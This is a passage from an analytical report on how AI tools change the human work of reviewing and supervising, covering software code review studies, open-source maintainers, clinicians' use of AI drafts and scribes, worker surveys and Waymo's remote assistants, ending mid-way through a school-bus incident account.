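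The trial included the time developers spent answering reviewers' comments, which differed little between the two groups of tasks, but not the time reviewers spent. The quality of the pull requests also looked similar, so there is no sign that AI moved much work or many errors to someone else. In the break-even model, human time per AI task was about 1.19 when it needed to be below 1.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero change.

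METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

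Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer spends five minutes giving instructions, leaves the agent alone for 40 minutes and then checks the result for ten, the task takes 55 minutes by the clock but 15 minutes of the developer's time. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and the second trial cannot show how much has changed since.

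### More code and less reading inside companies

Company records include people who would never volunteer for a trial, but their tasks are not assigned at random. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers' output across 43 weeks. In the weeks when they used Copilot most, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests for the same measured coding effort than in weeks without it, or about 29% less coding effort per pull request. This excludes reviewers' time, and engineers may have used Copilot most when their tasks suited it. Heilman and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

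*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens to code review when developers use AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

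| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

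The company got more substantive human review than before, although it covered a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. The number that no person reviewed also rose, from about 11 to 99.

Human time per pull request almost certainly fell. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, but submitted twice as many pull requests, and larger ones. Active days per pull request therefore fell by nearly half, although active days do not measure hours worked. AI may not account for all of the increase, since output was rising across the company. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%.

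They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, because pull requests increased faster than the reversal rate fell. In the identity R = N × p × L, N grew and p apparently did not, so total risk may well have increased. Reversals also reflect only the errors that somebody notices, which leaves out security weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited and code that will be hard to maintain.

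This looks more like the common account of automation than a break with it. The company used less labour for each change, while errors per change stayed about level on the best available measure. Conditions there also favoured AI, because the company had unlimited access to the tools and many new projects. In projects started before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

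Other companies report longer delays. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI use, with data on 22,000 developers. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took only about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

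He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, so their figure would not reflect a queue that delayed them all equally. The Faros comparison would include that delay, along with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. Neither figure measures labour, because a pull request can wait four days for a review that takes ten minutes.

### What reviewers report

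For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. They asked those who were already working before AI-assisted coding what had changed.

| | Worse or more often | Better or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
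| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who cannot explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row shows an improvement, perhaps because AI writes descriptions that people used to skip. The other rows suggest that reviewers have more supervisory work and possibly catch a smaller share of problems. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

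Reviewers used to supervise by exception, spending less time on code from colleagues with good records. Now they often cannot tell whether the colleague wrote the code, or even read it, so they can no longer rely on those records and have to read more or take more risk. One developer said that every pull request needs the scrutiny that an intern's would get.

### Work that moves to open-source maintainers

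An early study suggested that AI helps people who submit code to open-source projects at the expense of those who maintain it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) examined projects owned by Microsoft before and after the first preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021.

The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so they compared programming languages. Copilot's preview officially supported Python, JavaScript, Ruby, TypeScript and Go, but not others such as Java and C++. If the two groups of projects would otherwise have developed in parallel, any extra change in the supported languages was due to Copilot. The method fails if something else favoured those languages at the time, such as growing demand for Python.

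Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests, and each pull request needed slightly more correction after submission. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes). The most active quarter, the core developers, reviewed 6.5% more code but made 19% fewer commits of their own.

Extra reviewing probably does not explain that whole decline. By the paper's estimate, a typical core developer took on about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Each review would have to take as long as about 16 commits to explain the drop. Core developers may have bundled their work into fewer commits, since they submitted only about nine fewer pull requests a year out of 160. The statistical evidence was also weaker for the extra reviewing than for the drop in commits.

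The tool, now more than five years old, completed lines as people typed and could not carry out a task by itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern with more recent data. It used a classifier to detect AI-written Python in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI had raised output by 3.6% and that the benefit went to experienced developers. Neither study measured how many errors reached users.

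Maintainers have a clearer complaint about unsolicited work. The project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, paid people who reported security flaws. According to Xu and colleagues, it ended these payments in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' time without yielding useful findings.

If a report takes an hour to check, finding each real flaw takes five hours when one report in five is genuine, and fifty hours when only one in fifty is. Sending a report takes almost no effort in either case. Ending the payments removed a reason to send bad reports, but also the reward for finding real flaws, so the reduction in checking may have come with some added risk.

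It is less clear how common the problem is elsewhere. In a survey of reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% described low-effort, AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as at least a minor issue, but only 25.9% called them a major problem. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in June 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for open-source projects. GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off.

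### Adding an AI reviewer

If AI now writes code faster than people can review it, AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied a tool that GitHub launched in February 2025. The tool comments on pull requests but leaves the decision to a person. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 Python projects.

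After adopting the tool, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from human accounts rose by 8% and submissions from bots by 5%. The increase from human accounts peaked in the first month and later turned into a decline relative to the other projects, while bot submissions kept growing.

Review by the AI tool was associated with slightly faster merging of pull requests from human accounts. At any given moment, an open pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to merge if the tool had reviewed it, though this difference shrank as changes got larger. Pull requests from bots were about 21% less likely to merge at any given moment if the tool had reviewed them, so they stayed open longer.

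Most of these bots followed fixed rules to make routine changes, such as updating a component to its latest version. They were not generative, so the finding does not show that code from AI agents takes longer to review. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents, and those submitted 1.7% of all pull requests. People may also have used AI to write the code they submitted from their own accounts, but this cannot be determined from the data.

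The paper does not report how long maintainers spent reviewing pull requests. With 10% more pull requests, their total review time would fall only if the average time per request fell by more than about 9%. Maintainers who expected more work may have been the most likely to adopt the tool, in which case the tool did not cause all of the increase.

The survey by Newman and colleagues has the same problem. Of the developers who answered, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Most thought it had made their reviews better and faster, yet those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This may be because overloaded reviewers turned to AI more often. But METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on their impression that reviews were faster.

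Organisations disagree about how far AI should replace human code reviewers. Guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, and OWASP, a software security group, require a person to review every pull request. The company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

### The work of supervising an agent

Developers who use agents also supervise them before a colleague sees any of the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. The starting point was Sheridan's model of supervisory control, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

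Park and colleagues needed seven stages to describe the new work:

- **Plan:** The developer writes down the goal and the limits of the task. The plan also serves as the agent's first instructions, so teaching the machine is no longer a separate step at the start.
- **Monitor:** The developer follows the agent's reasoning and actions as it works.
- **Wait:** The developer leaves the agent alone, to supervise another one or to do something unrelated.
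- **Review:** The developer reads the finished code, runs tests or tries out the new feature.
- **Teach:** The developer tells the agent what to correct, and the agent starts work again.
- **Manual fix:** The developer makes the correction, usually because that is quicker than explaining it.
- **Update assets:** The developer records lessons in files that the agent will read before later tasks.

One task may go through several rounds of review and correction. In the break-even model, each round adds to the time for checking and repair. But waiting for an agent to work takes none of the developer's attention, so one person can run several agents at once.

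Park and colleagues then applied these stages to 102 Reddit discussions among developers. In the first 30, they found 366 passages about reviewing and 73 about monitoring. These counts measure what developers talk about, not how they spend their time, but they are consistent with a job in which people mostly judge finished work.

Some developers reduced the supervisory load by planning in more detail or by having a second agent criticise the first one's plan. Others relied on the files of recorded lessons, which could reduce the supervision needed per task as an agent does more work. If a file takes an hour to write and saves five minutes of correction on each task, the time saved equals the time spent after 12 tasks. The only evidence for such savings is developers' own reports.

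The need to understand the program is harder to reduce. Developers wanted to maintain that understanding as agents wrote more of the code, and some still wrote the most difficult parts themselves for that reason. Like the practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, this takes time that a count of reviews would not include.

### From code to finished software

A developer can write twice as much code without producing twice as much useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

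| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the program packaged for people to use. The gains shrink at each stage, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching applications. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula, this gives

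Q = (a × X^(−3) + (1 − a) × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Q is the output of one stage, X is the input from the previous stage, H is human effort, and a is the weight of X. Q, X and H all start at 1. If a is 0.5 and human effort stays the same, raising X to 2.8 increases output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would increase output by no more than 26%.

This pattern could reflect a shortage of reviewers, but developers may instead have had no reason to publish new versions more often, or may have put more into each version. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps had not.

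These results still allow for a substantial saving of labour. If developers worked the same hours as before, 30% more releases would mean about 23% less human time per release. The study did not measure working hours or errors in the software.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, reports much larger changes. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the company disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. Daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing each line.

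If reviewers still read every line at their 2024 speed, a workload that took them 11 minutes then would have grown to fill an eight-hour day. They probably now read a much smaller share of the code, or read it far less closely. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic also uses Claude to review code and automate safety audits.

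The prospectus does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes. The figures come from Anthropic's internal systems, and the company sells the product they describe. They also do not show that Anthropic needs fewer people. It grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so any labour saved per line of code came with much more labour in total. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has cost more than its staff, excluding pay in shares.

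## Evidence from office work and clinics

Unlike code review, most office work leaves no time-stamped record of each step, so researchers have had to rely on payroll data, observation, interviews and surveys. Clinics have better records because their software logs how long a doctor spends on each message and note.

People who say that AI has given them more to check may mean different things. Suppose a manager who reviews 20 reports a day at ten minutes each starts spending 250 minutes a day on reviews instead of 200. Each report may now take 12.5 minutes because its errors are harder to find. Colleagues may instead be sending 25 reports that each still take ten minutes. Or the manager may have used AI to start five extra reports that nobody asked for. Only the first change raises the supervisory load per report. In the second case, the firm needs more reviewing time but also gets more output.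 In the third, the extra reports may replace work that the firm would otherwise have paid someone else to do.

### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, lawyers, office clerks and software developers. The survey took place in late 2024, and the records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

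Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings and hours changed after the release. They found almost no difference, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either measure. In a Danish full-time week of 37 hours, 2% is about 45 minutes. The result also held for people who used a chatbot every day and for those who reported large benefits.

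Many users reported saving time, and 85% said they had moved that time to other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task the chatbot had sped up, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. A tool can therefore save time on a task without shortening the working week. The study did not measure output, so labour per task may still have fallen, as in the historical pattern.

About 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the tools where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 17% where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version or provided training. Humlum and Vestergaard used workers' descriptions of these tasks to class 35% of the new AI-related work as oversight, meaning quality review or ethics and compliance. Another 42% was producing new content, such as marketing copy, and most of the rest was fitting the tools into the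 workplace.

If the 35% share applied equally to both groups, about 3% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots would have a new oversight task, compared with 6% of those whose employers did. These figures probably understate the supervisory load, because a lawyer who corrects a chatbot's draft contract may see that as ordinary drafting and not report a new task. Some oversight also arose from other people's use of AI, as many teachers reported trying to detect homework that students had written with it. Chatbots had created new work for 4% of people who had never used one at work, and for 10% of teachers who had never done so.

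The records are also relevant to the worry about junior training. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the fall. The fall may have had another cause, or employers may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to replace them later.

Payroll data probably don't record the time a salaried employee spends sending prompts from home in the evening. The data also end before AI agents became common, and Humlum and Vestergaard did not count errors. Their study is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed people's paid hours by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about what people did in those hours.

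### Eight months in one company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied work that payroll data do not capture. From April to December 2025 they spent two days a week observing people at work in an American technology company with about 200 employees. They also followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. Their account first appeared in *Harvard Business Review* and is also available from the American Association for Physician Leadership as *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

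The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Designers and product managers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People sent prompts at lunch, in meetings or just before leaving their desks, and some ran several agents at once. One engineer had expected to work less but reported working the same amount or even more.

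Most of this was extra work that people chose to do. But when a designer wrote code, an engineer often had to review it. Engineers spent more time correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work, coaching them and finishing their incomplete pull requests. Much of this happened in chat threads or at someone's desk, so a count of code reviews would not include it. Each piece of work probably also took longer to check because the person who wrote it was not an engineer.

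The company may still have saved labour. Ranganathan and Ye report that employees absorbed work that might previously have justified hiring someone. Suppose an engineer would need six hours a week to write some code. If a designer spends three extra hours writing it and an engineer spends one extra hour correcting it, the company uses four hours of labour instead of six, even though both employees are busier.

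The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that made the company busier that year. Ranganathan and Ye do not report how many hours people worked before and after, or whether more errors got through. They warn that fatigue could lead to worse judgement and more mistakes, which is a plausible prediction rather than a finding. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that the project began without a fixed hypothesis. Ye was most surprised that people described feeling momentum while prompting, yet some felt stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. The same employee could therefore give different answers at different moments.

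### More than twenty companies

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers far more companies in less depth. Their research group at MIT, which Google helped to fund, studied more than twenty organisations in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, mainly by interviewing managers, technical leaders and workers. They found that people's work shifted from carrying out tasks to supervising them, but did not find significant layoffs.

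Many of the companies used generative AI for "near-routine" tasks, which vary too much for older software but come up often enough to keep experts from harder work. At other companies, the task was to assemble knowledge from many specialists. The drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, wanted AI to draft applications for drug approval from the company's own documents. Drug companies had already cut this stage from as much as twelve months to about six, and Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to cut it to three or four. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could lead this work with help from trusted human experts but not with the AI tool, because the person in charge would still have to be able to judge the tool's drafts.

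One company, which the study calls Zeta, makes its language model's output easier to check by using the model only to summarise and categorise customers' enquiries. A program with fixed rules then sends everyone in a category the same reply. Zeta did this because it could not predict exactly what the model would write. People can approve each standard reply once, so the remaining risk is mainly that the model puts an enquiry in the wrong category. Zeta gives up some flexibility but avoids having to review every message.

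More supervision can also be a sign of better work. Auditors used to examine a sample of a client's records, but AI can search all of them for anomalies. Armstrong and Shah doubt that this saves time overall, since somebody has to investigate the anomalies, but they think the audits may improve. The auditors handle more exceptions because the share of errors flagged, f, has risen, and the expected loss should fall as a result.

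The companies were only beginning to use agents. Armstrong and Shah compare agents to robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and passes anything unusual to a person. That software mostly needed help when it got stuck, but an agent often has several ways to reach the result, so the supervisor has to judge whether it chose well. Armstrong and Shah expect this to demand more of supervisors, but they had seen too few agents at work to measure it.

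The evidence comes from interviews at large, established companies, many of them still running pilots, so it is of little use for understanding start-ups that build their whole operation around AI. The companies had trouble measuring the benefits. One manufacturer had stopped trying to calculate productivity gains because too many other things affected its output. Without those measurements, the interviews can show that people supervise more than they used to, but not whether supervising takes less time than doing the work did.

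### Twice as many papers to review

The engineers in Ranganathan and Ye's study could talk in person to the colleagues whose code they were correcting, but academic reviewers usually can't do that with the people whose papers they review. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If the reviewers have the same total hours as before, they can spend a little under half as much time on each paper.

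The STOC 2027 programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. If so, each paper may also take longer to check, because a reviewer can no longer assume the author has worked through the argument. In response, the committee introduced experimental rules that limit authors to five papers and make submissions public, with their authors' names attached. Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers can use the video to spot problems quickly, since an author who does not understand a proof will probably struggle to explain it. They may also use AI.

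The count shows how quickly the number of papers can grow faster than the supply of reviewers, who take years to train. It does not show how much of the growth is due to AI, or how many of the extra papers contain good results. If many do, the extra reviewing is simply the work that comes with having more science to read.

### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have tested generative AI more carefully than most offices. Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and in 2023 some American hospitals began using generative AI to draft replies. The doctor sees the draft with the patient's message and can edit it or write a new reply.

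Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied these drafts at UC San Diego in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive drafts either at once (25 doctors) or three weeks later (27), and used 70 doctors who had not volunteered as a further comparison. The hospital's software timed 10,679 replies.

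The time between opening a message and starting the reply, which now included reading the draft, rose by 21.8%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this change was not statistically significant. Doctors in one group had typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds writing. For them, these percentages would mean about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

The replies also became 17.9% longer, so labour per character fell by roughly 15% while labour per reply stayed about the same. Whether this counts as a saving depends on whether patients wanted longer replies, which the study did not examine. Doctors sometimes changed the drafts substantially. One draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a painful elbow. The doctor kept only the first sentence and told the patient that an X-ray was unlikely to show much, so an examination should come first.

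Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, also found that clinicians spent less time writing and more time reading, in this case at a Dutch hospital. They examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians in the spring of 2024. The table gives median times in seconds. Each column's median was calculated separately, so the first two do not add up to the third.

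| How the clinician wrote the reply | Before starting to write | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From a draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From a draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster, but reading it took about as much time as they saved. In 57% of the cases in which they started from a draft, clinicians discarded nearly all of it and had to write a reply after reading it. The differences in total time could be due to chance, so v + e × w was close to 1 in the break-even model. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and may have chosen messages that suited it.

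Even when clinicians kept part of the draft, the whole reply took only four seconds less than one written from scratch, though it was about 60% longer. Fewer unusable drafts would therefore save little time by themselves. Clinicians would also have to read the drafts faster, or the hospital would have to send some replies without review.

Doctors nevertheless tend to find replying to patients easier with AI drafts. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested such drafts at Stanford in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*. In a five-week pilot described in *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and took as long to reply as before, but their average task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3. Drafts may make starting a reply less tiring, even if finishing it takes just as long.

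Other studies found mixed effects on time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes New York University research in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real hospitals, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used and saved time only in some places. The systems in these studies are now old, but more recent evidence suggests that some of the problems remain. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context.

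The San Diego and Dutch studies timed the replies but did not count the errors that reached patients. Joshua Biro and colleagues studied such errors in a simulation published in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors answered messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors sent roughly four in ten of the replies based on those drafts unedited. Some of the time that drafts appear to save may therefore come from doctors not checking them.

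### AI-written visit notes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician then corrects. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* lists three randomised trials of scribes. Each found that at least one tool reduced the time clinicians spent on notes or documentation.

Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to neither, for two months from November 2024. Doctors given Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% compared with those who had no scribe. Doctors given Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change.

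These averages include many visits in which doctors didn't use the scribe. Doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If all of the saving came from those visits, each note took about a third less time. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small proof-of-concept study in orthopaedics, found a similar difference. Doctors took an average of 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note and 81 seconds to write one themselves. Here v + e × w is about 0.7, clearly below the break-even point.

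The second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups receive the tool at different times in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, with no loss of note quality. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* also reports less burnout. In the third trial, each clinician tried two scribes in turn, and both burnout and time on notes fell.

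Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, who worked on a paper published alongside the first two trials, puts the time saved in those trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. In a post that OncoDaily reproduces, Singh adds that even these figures may be too high because of how the records software measures time. Twenty-two minutes is less than 5% of an eight-hour day.

A larger, non-randomised study also found modest time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. The users also saw about half a patient more per week, so they spent a little of the saved time on extra visits. The researchers doubt that such small savings fully explain the large falls in burnout that other studies have found.

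The trial by Lukac and colleagues supports that doubt. DAX Copilot saved no measurable time, yet its users' task load fell by about 40 points on a scale of 0 to 400. Nabla saved time, but its users' task load fell by about 32 points, just short of statistical significance. Supervisory load includes attention as well as time, and a doctor who no longer has to type while listening may be less tired after a visit of the same length.

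Scribes probably save more time than drafted replies because doctors can check the note against a fresh memory of the conversation. Someone answering a message may have to look up the patient's history to check the draft. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the generation effect, since the doctor took part in the conversation.

The trials are less informative about risk. Doctors in the study by Lukac and colleagues said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild adverse event but did not report how many inaccuracies stayed in the notes after review. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which combines 13 studies of scribes with research on other medical AI, rates the evidence on documentation time as low-certainty. Its average estimate is that scribes reduce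 documentation time, but the range of uncertainty includes no effect and an increase. It also includes single studies in which workload rose after hospitals introduced image-detection software or sepsis alerts, both of which give clinicians extra items to look at.

### What workers say in surveys

Surveys cover many more kinds of jobs than these trials do, but they rely on people's estimates of their own time. METR's first trial showed that even expert programmers can get these badly wrong. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that healthcare professionals who used generative AI for documentation thought it saved them about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar professionals who did not use it. Checking may have taken up some of the time they saved, or their burden may have had causes that a drafting tool does not affect. The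 study's estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Three widely quoted surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software with AI features, published a survey of 3,200 AI users in January 2026. Most said that AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of the time saved went on correcting, rewriting and checking the results. The company blamed generic AI tools, which compete with its own. On these figures, someone who saved five hours and spent two of them on rework would still gain three hours.

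The coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. In results published in September 2025, 40% had received some in the previous month, and they spent an average of almost two hours dealing with each instance. The recipient does this rework instead of the person who used AI, although recipients often had to guess whether AI was involved. Colleagues also sent each other poor work before 2022, and without a figure for that period, it is unclear how much of the two hours is new.

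Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed nearly 1,500 American workers for an article published in March 2026. People whose work required a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those whose work required little. People who used AI to take over repetitive tasks reported less burnout. The two results are compatible, since handing over a dull task can be a relief while watching several tools at once is tiring. But the firm surveyed people only once, so the results cannot show whether oversight made them tired or whether demanding jobs involve both more oversight and more fatigue.

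## Evidence from systems supervised only by exception

If the historical pattern continues, some deployments should need less labour per case without an increase in errors, even though people no longer review every case. Driverless taxis, breast screening and customer service partly test this prediction. Users of AI agents are also moving away from approving each action.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Nobody watches the cars continuously. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request to a remote assistant, who may check whether a passenger is still inside or suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026, published by his office, that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars.

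That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that each week the fleet drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or a little under two minutes per ride. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, human drivers would need 200,000 hours to cover the same distance, about 17 times the assistants' hours. The comparison leaves out mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, some of whom an ordinary taxi firm also needs.

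The software in Waymo's cars decides when to request advice from a person, and it usually resolves the problem before anyone answers. It can also reject the advice. Waymo designed the cars to pull over somewhere safe if they cannot keep a stable connection.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver.

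| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

These rates count every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. They imply about three crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and it lists them so that other researchers can repeat the work. The human crash rates come from police records, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adds a national estimate of crashes not reported to the police, which may not fit these cities. But even if the true human rate were only half as high as estimated, Waymo's injury rate would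 still be 64% lower.

A more basic limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The data are also too limited to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even an average driver would have had only about three over this distance.

With those reservations, driverless taxis resemble airliners, since labour and risk per mile both fell. Two incidents show how the supervision can fail.

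The first involved a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal accident investigator NTSB, an empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had correctly flagged the case, but the car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear in the crash comparison.

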